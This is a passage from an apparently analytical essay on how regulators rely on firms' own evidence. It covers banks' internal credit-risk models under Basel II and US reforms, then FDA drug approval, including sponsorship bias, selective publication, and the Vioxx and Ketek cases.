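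Because the two groups might have contained different kinds of company, Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, when only one of the banks had moved the relevant portfolio to IRB. Both banks were estimating the same probability of default (PD), because a company that defaults on one German loan generally counts as defaulting on all of them. The PDs were 22 to 29 percent lower for the portfolios under IRB, where they determined the capital requirement. At the median PD of 0.38 percent, removing that gap would raise the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

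Part of the gap may come from caution in the estimates that did not set capital, which were too high on average. But that caution can't explain why the IRB estimates were well below the actual default rate.

In theory, a firm's judgement should favour the firm more when it has more to gain, and the German data fit this well. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default than better-capitalised banks for the same company in the same year. So did banks that relied more on lending for their income. The underestimation disappeared at the best-capitalised banks, those with capital ratios above 16.7 percent. Poor modelling alone would not obviously produce this pattern.

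The underestimation was also greatest for the safest-looking companies, where the formula is steepest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest reported PDs, banks reported 0.06 percent on average, but 0.53 percent defaulted. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because sorting loans by a noisy estimate puts many accidental underestimates in the lowest group even if the bank is honest. But the same noise should also produce overestimates in the highest group, and Behn and colleagues found that default rates exceeded reported PDs there too, by a factor of 1.2.

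The same caution applies to the best-known figure from Behn and colleagues, which they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation. If actual default rates had replaced reported PDs, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76 percent more than the existing requirement for the unsecured part of these loans. The quarter of loans that looked safest accounted for €24.4 billion of that. Because the capital formula is steepest at low PDs, an accidental underestimate lowers required capital more than an equally large overestimate raises it, so honest error would also create some shortfall. The figure therefore measures how far capital fell below what regulators intended, but not how much of the gap was deliberate.

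Interest rates are the main evidence that banks knew they were understating risk. Banks charged higher rates on the loans for which they reported less risk, even to the same company in the same year. The credit register doesn't record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues inferred them from loan repayments and company accounts, for only 11,759 observations, about 4 percent of the total. A bank may also charge more because a customer has few alternatives. The rates are good evidence that at least some banks thought their customers were riskier than they had reported, but this evidence is weaker than the evidence on the probabilities of default (PDs) themselves.

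The banks do not seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans, whose PDs did not change significantly when they moved to IRB. The problem was in new lending. Among IRB loans, the PDs of those made in the year after the reform underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, than the PDs of those made in the year before. There was no such difference among loans outside IRB. One possible mechanism is that banks left out negative "soft" information, such as a loan officer's bad impression of a company's managers. This would lower PDs without changing the model that the supervisor approved.

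The models that banks moved to IRB were slightly better than the others at distinguishing companies that would default from companies that would not. Basel II's designers were right that banks knew which borrowers were riskier, but the banks understated the risk of nearly all of them.

### Innocent explanations

Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and they examine several other explanations. Old loans in the approved portfolios showed the problem less than new ones did, which is evidence against one of these explanations, that banks had their most optimistic models approved first. If they had, old and new loans should have shown the problem equally.

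A "winner's curse" is harder to dismiss. Suppose five banks make honest but imperfect estimates of a company's risk. The most optimistic bank will probably offer the best terms and win the business, and the register will record only that bank's estimate. Reported PDs would then be too low even if no bank had deliberately lowered its estimate. This explanation fits the finding that the problem lay in new loans, and Behn and colleagues accept that it may have contributed. But a bank that sincerely thought a company was safe should have charged it a lower interest rate, and the IRB loans carried higher rates.

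Reported risk and actual losses were further apart under the advanced version, which gives banks more discretion, than under the foundation version. This counts against another possible explanation, that rigid rules stopped banks from correcting models they knew were out of date, because banks with more freedom should then have done better. The evidence is limited, because the differences mostly lost statistical significance when Behn and colleagues controlled for the bank and the company.

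Alternatively, the higher interest rates might have compensated banks for loans that tend to default together, which are riskier than other loans with the same average default rate. Such loans should default less than others in good years and more in bad ones, but the IRB loans defaulted more in both.

Behn and colleagues consider it possible that supervisors missed the problem because banks had captured them, but think the results fit overstretched supervisors equally well. Supervisors assessed hundreds of models one at a time, so they had much less data on each than the researchers had on all of them together. They also did not see the interest rates. Supervisors might instead have known about the problem and allowed it, to encourage banks to adopt IRB. Behn and colleagues doubt this because senior officials later described the flaws as something to fix.

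Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors could solve the problem by building the models themselves. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If a supervisor's model relied on a company's debt ratio, for instance, banks would seek out companies with low debt but other weaknesses.

### Other banks, other countries, other risks

Mariathasan and Merrouche studied 115 banks in 21 countries between 2004 and 2010. After a bank received approval to use IRB, its risk-weighted assets fell by 2.9 percentage points as a share of total assets. This raised the average bank's capital ratio by 0.64 percentage points, at a time when regulators were debating increases of about two points. The evidence is weaker than the German comparison because balance sheets do not show individual borrowers. A bank may have switched to safer loans, or received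 only the modest reduction in capital requirements that Basel II intended.

More tellingly, the fall was larger at weakly capitalised banks, in countries where supervisors had weak legal powers, and where supervisors had many IRB banks to oversee. The effect of supervisors' workload agrees with Aghion and Tirole's prediction that an overloaded principal loses real authority. Among banks that later failed, reported risk rose beforehand only at those that had not adopted IRB, and it fell at weakly capitalised IRB banks.

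In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared risk estimates from banks that each held a share of the same American syndicated loan. The banks faced the same borrower on the same terms, so differences in the contract cannot explain differences in their estimates. Banks with less capital reported lower risk than other members of the same syndicate. This adds to the German results because it comes from a different country and does not depend on the order in which banks adopted IRB.

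In July 2013 the Basel Committee published a test in which 32 large international banks rated the same hypothetical portfolios of governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky they were. At the extremes, differences in banks' practices could move a capital ratio two percentage points above or below a benchmark of 10 percent, though most banks were closer. The test measured disagreement, not bias, because nobody knew the right answers. The borrowers were also of kinds that rarely default, so even honest banks had little data on them. But if two banks with identical loans can report capital ratios of 8 and 12 percent, an investor or supervisor can't learn much by comparing the ratios.

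Banks also estimate their own trading risk, and regulators can check these estimates much sooner. Each bank reports a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100, and supervisors count how often its losses exceed that figure. If the estimate is accurate, this should happen on two or three days in a year of 250 trading days. If it happens too often, the bank must multiply its reported risk by up to 4, instead of the usual 3, when it calculates the capital it must hold.

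*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that losses exceeded banks' own risk estimates more often after their capital had fallen. Under-reporting was also more common at banks with larger trading operations. *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) reports that under-reporting was concentrated near the point where the penalties begin. This pattern suggests that banks were responding to the rules and not just making mistakes.

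Sizova collected data on 17 American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2019 and concluded that the penalties are too weak. Banks that had under-reported more in the past were less likely to report a switch to a model that would raise their capital requirements. If daily results are normally distributed, a bank that reports 30 percent less than its true risk would have losses above its reported figure on about 13 days a year, enough for the maximum penalty. It would then hold capital of 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 times its true risk, less than the 3 times an honest bank must hold. The real deterrent is the supervisor's power to withdraw approval for the model, which works only if banks expect the supervisor to use it.

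### Defenders' replies and the 2008 crisis

Supporters of internal models can accept much of this evidence and still defend them. The Basel Committee attributed up to three quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights to real differences in what they owned, and Basel II was supposed to produce that variation. A PD is also meant to describe an average year, so defaults should exceed it in a recession. That is a fair objection to studies of the crisis years alone, but it can't explain why IRB estimates in Germany were still too low in 2012, or why the same banks' other estimates were not.

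The best reply is that the alternative, Basel I's flat capital charge, did not reward banks for lending to safer companies. Banks using the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach increased their lending by about 9 percent compared with other German banks, especially to companies with low reported probabilities of default. If those companies had good projects, the public benefited from the extra lending, though it also bore the risk of banks holding less capital. Behn and colleagues do not estimate which effect was larger. Their data show that banks biased the risk measurements, but not that the public would have been better off if Basel II had kept the flat charge.

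The evidence also doesn't show that self-measured credit risk caused the financial crisis. Germany adopted IRB only months before the crisis began, and American commercial banks were still calculating their requirements under the older rules in 2007. Many of the firms at the centre of the crisis were not commercial banks. Tarullo (2014), in *Rethinking the Aims of Prudential Regulation*, points out that Lehman Brothers was not subject even to the standards for bank holding companies. The investment banks are a partial exception, because from 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest of them, including Lehman, calculate capital by methods based on Basel II. Banks had also used their own models for trading risk since the 1990s, and large trading losses contributed to the crisis.

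A more defensible claim is that IRB left some banks less able to absorb losses and made the weak ones harder to identify. In Mariathasan and Merrouche's data, failed banks' reported risk gave less warning if the banks had measured it themselves, which supports the second part of the claim.

### The output floor

The Basel Committee responded in 2017 by limiting the models instead of abolishing them. It raised the minimum probability of default that a bank may use, specified more closely how banks must make their estimates, and added an output floor, which prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of what they would be under the standard weights.

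For a bank that holds only unsecured company loans like the one in the worked example, the standard charge is €8 per €100, so the floor is €5.80. That is more than the €4.89 required at a PD of 0.38 percent, so the bank must hold €5.80 whether it reports 0.38 or 0.285 percent. It no longer gains anything by understating the PD, and the supervisor doesn't need to know which figure is right. For these loans, the floor binds whenever the PD is below about 0.55 percent.

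The floor brings back a problem that Basel II set out to remove. Below 0.55 percent, safer lending no longer reduces the requirement, so this bank again has a reason to prefer the riskier of two safe companies. The effect is weaker for a real bank because the floor applies to its total rather than to each loan.

European banks still use internal models for credit risk, and the European Union began phasing in the floor in 2025. Supervisors have also put more effort into checking the models. The European Central Bank began a review in 2017 that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff, according to Behn and colleagues. These figures give some idea of how much work it takes a regulator to judge such models.

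### Models that the regulator builds

The United States went further. In May 2014 Tarullo, then a governor of the Federal Reserve and a leading figure in its work on bank regulation, proposed discarding IRB. He argued that the complexity and opacity of banks' own risk weights created "manifold risks of gaming, mistake, and monitoring difficulty". He also argued that the models relied on short runs of past data, so they would set capital requirements too low after a few good years and give too little weight to rare disasters. He still expected banks to use internal models for their own management, but not to set their legal minimum capital.

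American banks had less to lose from this than European ones. A 2010 law known as the Collins Amendment already prevented a large bank's capital requirement from falling below the generally applicable standard, in effect an output floor of 100 percent. Once the standard calculation required more capital than a bank's own models did, the bank could not lower its requirement further by understating its borrowers' probabilities of default.

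Tarullo's preferred replacement was the stress test, which the Federal Reserve had developed since the crisis. Each year the Fed uses its own models to project each large bank's losses, income and capital in a hypothetical severe recession, with high unemployment and falling house prices. The banks supply data on their loans and securities, but the Fed does not use their loss estimates. Because the Fed applies the same scenario and models to every bank, the results are comparable. The test can also account for banks with similar assets losing money at the same time, which the IRB formula represents only through a fixed correlation.

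The stress tests show that a regulator can catch up with the firms it oversees. Before the crisis, regulators relied on banks because banks had the models. Within about five years the Fed had built its own, because it had the legal power to demand detailed data, staff to analyse them, and many past defaults to estimate losses from. Tarullo acknowledged that the tests took a great deal of work for both regulators and banks.

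The Fed's models have not been proven accurate. Tarullo, who helped create them, bases his case on their design. Unlike an error in a bank's own model, an error in the Fed's model affects every large bank at once. Banks can also move into assets whose risk the Fed underestimates, an example of Goodhart's law.

### The 2026 proposal

On March 19, 2026, the US banking regulators proposed much of what Tarullo had suggested. The largest banks currently calculate their capital requirements twice, once with standard weights and once with their own models for credit risk and operational risk (losses from such things as fraud, lawsuits and system failures). According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), they would use one set of calculations instead. Their own models would no longer count for credit or operational risk,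 but banks could still use them for market risk, where daily trading results provide a faster check.

The regulators expect total capital in the banking system to fall modestly under the 2026 package, which replaced a 2023 proposal that also removed the credit models. The 2023 proposal would have raised requirements at the affected banks by an estimated 16 percent, and a 2024 revision would have raised them by 9 percent at the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Regulators with very different views on how much capital banks need have thus agreed that banks should not measure their own credit risk to set capital requirements.

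The proposal is not yet final. The comment period ended on June 18, and Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1 that she expected the Fed to vote by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). As published in March, the proposal set no deadline for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*).

### Should the regulator publish its models?

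The Fed long kept the details of its stress-test models from the banks, partly to stop them from tailoring their balance sheets to the test. Banks complained that they could not plan for or challenge a requirement produced by a model they could not see. Bank groups sued in December 2024, the same month the Fed announced plans to revise the tests.

On September 30, 2026, the Fed voted 6–1 to seek public comment on its stress test scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The averaging starts in 2028, and the Fed expects the changes to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). Earlier in September, Bowman had said that the Fed planned to publish the models' equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations (金融界, 2026,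 *美联储拟公开压力测试模型与计算公式，资本缓冲改用近两次测试均值*).

Bowman argued that openness would make the models more accurate and more accountable. Outsiders may well find errors that the Fed's staff have missed, and a bank that faces a binding requirement has a reasonable claim to know how the regulator set it. Michael Barr, the only governor who voted against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken the tests and therefore the banks' resilience.

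Both could be right. If the published equations understate the losses on one kind of commercial property loan, an academic might report the mistake during the comment period, but a bank might notice it, keep quiet and buy more of those loans. Banks have more money at stake than academics and more staff to look for such mistakes, so the Fed will have to watch for assets that banks start buying more of after it publishes the equations.

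## Trial comparisons and inspections: drug approval

Drug companies regulate themselves less than Boeing or the German banks do. They produce the evidence about their own drugs, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges it. This is barely delegation, because testing medicines was never the agency's job. The law keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has convinced the FDA that it works and is safe enough. Aghion and Tirole noted that even a regulator who knows little can put the burden of proof on firms like this. Proposals for an FDA-style AI regulator usually copy this feature.

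The company still makes many choices that affect the evidence, including which drugs to test, what to compare them with and which results to send to medical journals. Universities and governments also run trials of some of the same drugs, so researchers can measure how much the results depend on who pays for the trial.

### From the first human trial to approval

Before giving a new drug to people, the sponsor tests it on animals and sends the FDA the results, with a plan for the first human trial. The FDA has 30 days to object. It can forbid the trial, or halt any later one, if it poses an unreasonable risk. An ethics board must also approve each trial.

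| Stage | What the sponsor does | What the FDA does |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Gives the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find safe doses | Receives reports of serious side effects; can halt the trial |
| Phase 2 | Tests up to several hundred patients for signs of benefit and chooses a dose | Meets the sponsor to advise on the design of phase 3 |
| Phase 3 | Compares the drug with a placebo or another treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients | Comments on the design and the statistical plan; can halt the trial |
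| Application | Submits the results of its trials, with data on each patient | Reruns analyses, inspects some trial sites, then approves the drug or explains its refusal |
| After approval | Reports side effects and runs any further trials the FDA requires | Can require new warnings or withdraw the drug |

The FDA bases its decision mainly on the "pivotal" trials, which are usually in phase 3. Researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or to a comparison treatment. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know which treatment each patient is getting. Before the trial starts, the sponsor has to name the primary outcome, the result that will decide whether the trial succeeded. Otherwise the sponsor could measure 20 outcomes and report only the one that improved.

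The application contains data on each patient, so FDA statisticians can go beyond the sponsor's averages and check whether a benefit disappears when they count dropouts differently or leave out a suspicious hospital. European regulators have traditionally relied on the analyses that companies submit.

The FDA's power to demand proof that a drug works dates from 1962. Under the previous law, from 1938, a company had to show only that its drug was safe, and it could start selling the drug if the FDA didn't object in time. Congress changed this after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly asking for more data. The 1962 law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. For more than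 half a century, as Eyewire News explains, the FDA typically took this to mean two successful trials.

Regulators want two trials mostly because an ineffective drug is much less likely to pass both by chance. By convention, a drug passes a trial if an inert substance would do as well no more than 2.5 percent of the time. An inert drug therefore has a 2.5 percent chance of passing one trial, but only about a 0.06 percent chance (0.025 × 0.025) of passing two.

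### The same drugs under different funders

The broadest evidence on sponsorship comes from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. Its *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 17 to 37 percent). If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 company-funded ones would. In the six papers that checked this, company-funded studies' conclusions also agreed less often with their own results.

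Lundh and colleagues infer an industry bias that standard checks of study quality do not detect. Their review measures how often results favour sponsors, but not by how much. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* reports that 19 of the review's 75 papers gave the size of the effect, in ways too different to combine.

This kind of comparison cannot easily separate bias from good judgement. A company that drops its weak drugs early and pays for large trials of the promising ones should get more favourable results even if it runs every trial honestly.

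*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials of the same drugs under different funders. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the only funder of 14 trials that compared it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding.

Trials also differ in the patients they recruit, so Oostrom compared each drug with the other treatment in the same trial. The antidepressant paroxetine is one example.

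| Trials of paroxetine against a placebo | Responded to paroxetine | Responded to placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine's maker involved | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Paroxetine's maker not involved | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

More patients responded in the first group of trials whichever treatment they took, so comparing 47 percent with 25 percent would exaggerate the effect of sponsorship. The better estimate is 16 − 2, or 14 percentage points.

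Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug's advantage over the other treatments was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its maker was involved. That difference is about half the average advantage of 0.35. Sponsorship also raised a drug's chance of being the most effective treatment in its trial by 28 percentage points, from a base of 39 percent.

The effect was larger in comparisons between rival companies' trials (83 percent of the average advantage) than in comparisons between company-funded and independent ones (39 percent). One would expect this if money biases results, because a rival, unlike an independent researcher, has a reason to make the drug look worse. Lucky early results explain little of the effect, which fell by 15 percent when Oostrom used only trials from after the drug's approval.

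Most of the data concern antidepressants, and the effect for antipsychotics alone was not statistically significant. Kush Dhody, president of a company that runs trials for drug makers, warned in Drug Discovery News that the result may not generalise to other medicines. His worry is reasonable, because depression trials rely on an observer's score of the patient's symptoms and many patients improve on a placebo, which leaves more room for bias than in a trial that counts deaths.

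### Comparator, dose and publication

Researchers disagree about how sponsors get better results. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists possibilities ranging from how the question is framed to "spin" in the conclusions. A sponsor can either design and run a trial in its drug's favour, or run a fair trial and then publish selectively.

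Oostrom found little sign of the first. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same drugs were similar in dose, length, size and the severity of patients' illness. The differences she could observe explained about 4 percent of the sponsorship effect, but the confidence interval runs from −38 to 45 percent, so they might explain nearly half of it. She also could not observe some aspects of the trials, such as how closely doctors monitored patients.

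Selective publication seems to matter much more. Sponsored trials were considerably more likely to reach a journal if the sponsor's drug had done well, and this link was weak for unsponsored trials. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials, and adding them to the sample reduced the sponsorship effect by a fifth. But many more trials are probably missing, since the sample had results for only 23 percent of the 163 relevant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If the sample included only a quarter of the trials that were run, and the missing ones resembled the 77, selective publication would explain about 90 percent of the effect. This is a rough calculation, and some registered trials may never have finished. The effect shrank after 2005, when leading journals began to refuse trials not registered in advance, which also suggests that selective publication contributed to it.

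Oostrom's method compares trials with the same comparator, so the 0.17 excludes any advantage a company gains by choosing a weak one. She also found that companies do choose weaker comparators for their drugs, so the total advantage of paying for the trials is probably larger than 0.17.

The cause of the bias matters for regulation because selective publication misleads doctors more than it misleads the FDA. Oostrom estimates that properly discounting sponsored results would reduce approvals of psychiatric drugs by about 10 percent, unless regulators already allow for the bias. The FDA has access to many trials that journals never published, so the true figure is probably lower. The agency has less protection against a weak comparator or a badly chosen outcome, unless its staff object while the sponsor is still designing the trial.

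### What journals left out

A sponsor must send the FDA its plan for a trial before the trial starts, and must report the results when it seeks approval. The agency therefore knows about failed trials and any change in the primary outcome. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA reviewer, used the agency's files to check what doctors could read about antidepressants in journals.

His first study, from 2008, covered 74 trials of 12 drugs. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* reports that the FDA judged 38 of the trials positive and that journals published all but one of these. Most of the others were never published or were published in a way that made them look successful. The exaggeration varied by drug. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the effect in the FDA's files was 10 percent smaller than the published effect for fluoxetine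 (Prozac) and 41 percent smaller for nefazodone.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer drugs. The effect sizes below are the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
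| Patients | 12,564 | 13,747 |
| Share of non-positive trials that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Journals thus exaggerated the older drugs' benefit by about a third and the newer drugs' by about a fifth. For the newer drugs, this exaggeration disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. They found no reporting bias for the two drugs approved in 2013. They credit the improvement to trial registration and a 2007 law that made companies post results, but think lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of it anyway.

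Two failed trials of the newer drug desvenlafaxine show how a company can publish trials while obscuring their failure. The only article about them combined the two trials and handled dropouts by a different method from the primary analysis. The combined result was statistically significant, but would not have been with the original method. Readers had to reach the fifth page of the results to learn that neither trial had succeeded on its own.

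The FDA sees every trial and may still approve a drug that failed most of them. Vilazodone, which it approved in 2011, had passed two trials and failed five, and journals published only the two successes. The published effect size was 0.28, compared with 0.16 in the FDA's files. If a company tests an inert drug seven times, the chance of at least two successes is about 1.2 percent, roughly 20 times the chance of passing two out of two. Low doses may explain three of vilazodone's failures, because those trials tested only 20 milligrams or less, while both successful trials used 40. The FDA, unlike a doctor who read only journals, could weigh these facts because it had all seven trials.

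The FDA's access to trial data also helped with Celebrex, a painkiller that its maker promoted as gentler on the stomach. In 2000 a leading medical journal published six months of results from a large trial in which patients on Celebrex had fewer ulcers and related complications. The FDA had results for a longer period, over which Celebrex's advantage in avoiding serious complications largely disappeared, and it kept the standard stomach warning on the label.

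### Vioxx

The FDA did less well with a similar painkiller, Merck's Vioxx, which it approved in May 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, Vioxx caused about half as many serious stomach problems as naproxen, an older painkiller. But the article published in 2000 reported 17 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx and 4 among those taking naproxen. The FDA's files showed 20 for Vioxx, including three that came too late for the article.

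Merck argued that the trial's most important safety result, the difference in heart risk between Vioxx and naproxen, arose because naproxen protected the heart, not because Vioxx harmed it. The trial had no placebo group, for the good reason that patients with rheumatoid arthritis need pain relief, so it couldn't show which explanation was right.

The FDA's outside advisers discussed the heart attacks in February 2001, and the agency then negotiated with Merck over the wording of a warning until April 2002. In September 2004, a trial of Vioxx for preventing bowel polyps found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as with a placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug, which around 20 million Americans had taken. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The total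 is uncertain because they extrapolated it from a study of one health plan's members and from Merck's trials, but even a much smaller number would be a disaster.

FDA reviewers had the heart attack data and understood what they might mean, unlike the aviation staff who certified the 737 MAX without a full account of its software. But once a drug was on sale, the agency could not legally order the company to change the label or run a new safety trial. Merck was meanwhile running other trials, including one after approval whose stated purpose was to show that its drug caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen. Oostrom reports that Merck's chief scientist called it one of several "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant". In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the powers it had lacked.

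The FDA shares the blame with the law. It could have threatened to withdraw approval, and Graham told the Senate in November 2004 that the agency's drug-approval office resisted safety findings about medicines it had already approved. An agency that approves a drug has its own reputation to protect, so it, like the drug's maker, has a reason to play down a danger.

### Ketek and the inspection of trial sites

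All these checks depend on the patients being real. In 2001 the FDA's advisers saw signs that Ketek, an antibiotic, might damage the liver, and the agency asked for a large safety study. The sponsor, Aventis, recruited more than 1,800 doctors, who enrolled about 24,000 patients in a few months. Anne Kirkman-Campbell, a doctor in Alabama, enrolled more than 400, more than any other doctor, and was paid $400 for each. An FDA inspector visited her practice in 2002 because she had enrolled so many and discovered that she had invented patients, for which she went to prison for 57 months.

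David Ross, an FDA doctor who had worked on the Ketek review, reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007 that the FDA then inspected nine more of the busiest sites, found serious violations, and referred four of the ten sites for criminal investigation. But in January 2003, officials let the outside advisers see the study's results without telling them about the fraud, which was still under investigation, and the advisers voted for approval. The FDA later set the study aside and approved Ketek in April 2004, relying for safety partly on reports of side effects from countries where the drug was already on sale. Such reports miss many cases, so they could not replace the study the FDA had considered necessary. By the end of 2006, there were 53 reported cases of liver damage linked to Ketek. In February 2007, the FDA withdrew approval for two of its three uses.

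The inspection worked, but the agency failed afterwards. A contractor's employee who had visited the Alabama practice later told Congress that she had suspected fraud and warned Aventis. Aventis said it had not recognised the problem as fraud. Whichever account is right, the company's own monitoring didn't stop the data from reaching the FDA, whereas a single government visit exposed the problem.

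The FDA rarely inspects clinical trial sites. In 2007 the inspector general of the health department estimated that the agency had inspected about 1 percent of sites between 2000 and 2005, mostly after the trials had finished. The inspector general had to estimate because the FDA had no complete list of sites. The figure includes many trials that never supported an application, so the share is higher for trials that influence approvals.

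Even a low inspection rate can catch the most damaging frauds if inspectors choose sites well. If 1 percent of sites invent data, an inspector who visits ten at random has only about a 10 percent chance of finding one that does. But a site that invents a handful of patients hardly changes a study of 24,000, and one that invents hundreds will stand out by its size. Inspectors are more likely to miss moderate carelessness spread over many sites, which can hide a side effect just as effectively as fraud can.

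### Fees and deadlines

Since 1992 drug companies have paid for much of the FDA's work. Reviews in the 1980s often took more than two years, so Congress let the agency charge fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to goals for review speed. The FDA now aims to decide on most standard applications within ten months and on priority ones within six. For most new drugs, a 60-day check of the application is added to these times. A company pays more than $4 million for a full application, whatever the decision, and fees cover roughly two thirds of the drug programme's costs. The FDA negotiates the terms with industry every five years. The current terms run to 2027 and include hiring goals, which the FDA reports on in its *PDUFA and BsUFA Quarterly Hiring Updates*.

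Critics see this as a form of capture, since the agency depends on money from the companies it judges. But a company cannot avoid its fee by finding a friendlier reviewer, and it pays the same amount whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug. The deadlines are a more serious concern. Daniel Carpenter, a co-editor of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, and two colleagues reported in 2008 that the FDA approved many drugs in the last two months before a deadline, and that these drugs more often needed new safety warnings or left the market. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but Carpenter found the same pattern in a later study with corrected data. Drugs that the FDA approved soon after a deadline were less risky. They should have been at least as risky if the pattern arose only because difficult cases take longer and may involve riskier drugs.

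Before 1962, a drug was approved automatically if the regulator didn't respond in time. Reviewers who run out of time can now still refuse approval, but the deadline studies suggest that haste makes approval more likely, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts, even where trained staff have all the data.

### The cost of caution

Economists have long made the opposite complaint, that the FDA is too slow and demands too much. Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs each year without keeping many useless ones off the market. AIDS activists made a similar case in the late 1980s, when people were dying while drugs that might help them were still in trials. An official who approves a dangerous drug can expect a congressional hearing, but rarely answers for patients who die because a good drug came two years late, since those patients are hard to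 identify.

*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) argues that a single approval standard is too strict for some diseases and too lax for others. It weighs the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. By that measure, the acceptable chance that an inert drug passes is about 25 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and less than 2 percent for prostate cancer. The usual limit is 2.5 percent.

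The FDA replies that promising drugs often fail. In 2017 it published 22 cases in which a phase 3 trial contradicted encouraging phase 2 results, most often because the drug didn't work. Without the larger trial, patients would have taken those drugs and perhaps forgone better ones. The agency also offers several faster routes to approval for drugs that treat serious diseases, and since it began charging user fees it has generally reviewed new drugs faster than its European counterpart. The Vioxx and Ketek cases don't refute the economists, because people investigate bad approvals much more thoroughly than bad delays.

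### Fewer reviewers since 2025

The FDA has an advantage over the aviation regulator because it kept enough experts to judge the evidence itself, but it now has fewer of them. The FDA's *CDER & CBER Net Hiring Data* covers the two centres that review drugs and biologics (vaccines and other medicines from living sources). Their combined staff fell 19 percent, from 7,417 to 6,010, between October 2024 and the end of December 2025. In April 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced cuts that included around 3,500 FDA employees, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Other staff retired early. PharmaVoice reported that many managers with decades of experience left. Such managers are best able to handle applications unlike earlier ones.

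The effect on reviews is not yet clear. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* concluded that the system had kept working through the year but with much less margin for error. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* reported an investment bank's analysis that found missed deadlines rose sharply in the third quarter of 2025 and the approval rate fell to 73 percent, from an average of about 87 percent. The approval rate may have fallen because overloaded staff couldn't resolve their doubts in time, or because that quarter's applications were weaker. Neither measure shows whether reviewers are missing problems, which may take years to appear.

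The agency has since tried to rebuild, but it still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Marty Makary resigned as commissioner in May, and the Senate had not confirmed a successor by December 1, when *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported the latest temporary appointment.

### One pivotal trial instead of two

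In February 2026 Makary and Vinay Prasad, then the FDA's chief medical and scientific officer, announced that the agency would by default require one pivotal trial, together with confirmatory evidence such as laboratory findings or data on related drugs. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million and said that dropping the second would bring drugs to market sooner. They accept the arithmetic behind two trials but think it suits conditions in which companies test substances almost blindly. Developers now usually know how a drug is supposed to act in the body and can check whether it does. Prasad and Makary add that a second trial doesn't help if both use an obsolete comparator, and that reviewers can examine a single trial more closely.

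The strength of this argument depends on how many of the drugs that reach a pivotal trial really work. Suppose 10,000 drugs reach a pivotal trial, and a trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time.

| | Half of the drugs work | One in ten works |
|---|---|---|
| Working drugs that pass one trial | 4,500 | 900 |
| Inert drugs that pass one trial | 125 | 225 |
| Inert share of approvals with one trial | 2.7% | 20% |
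| Inert share of approvals with two trials | 0.1% | 0.7% |
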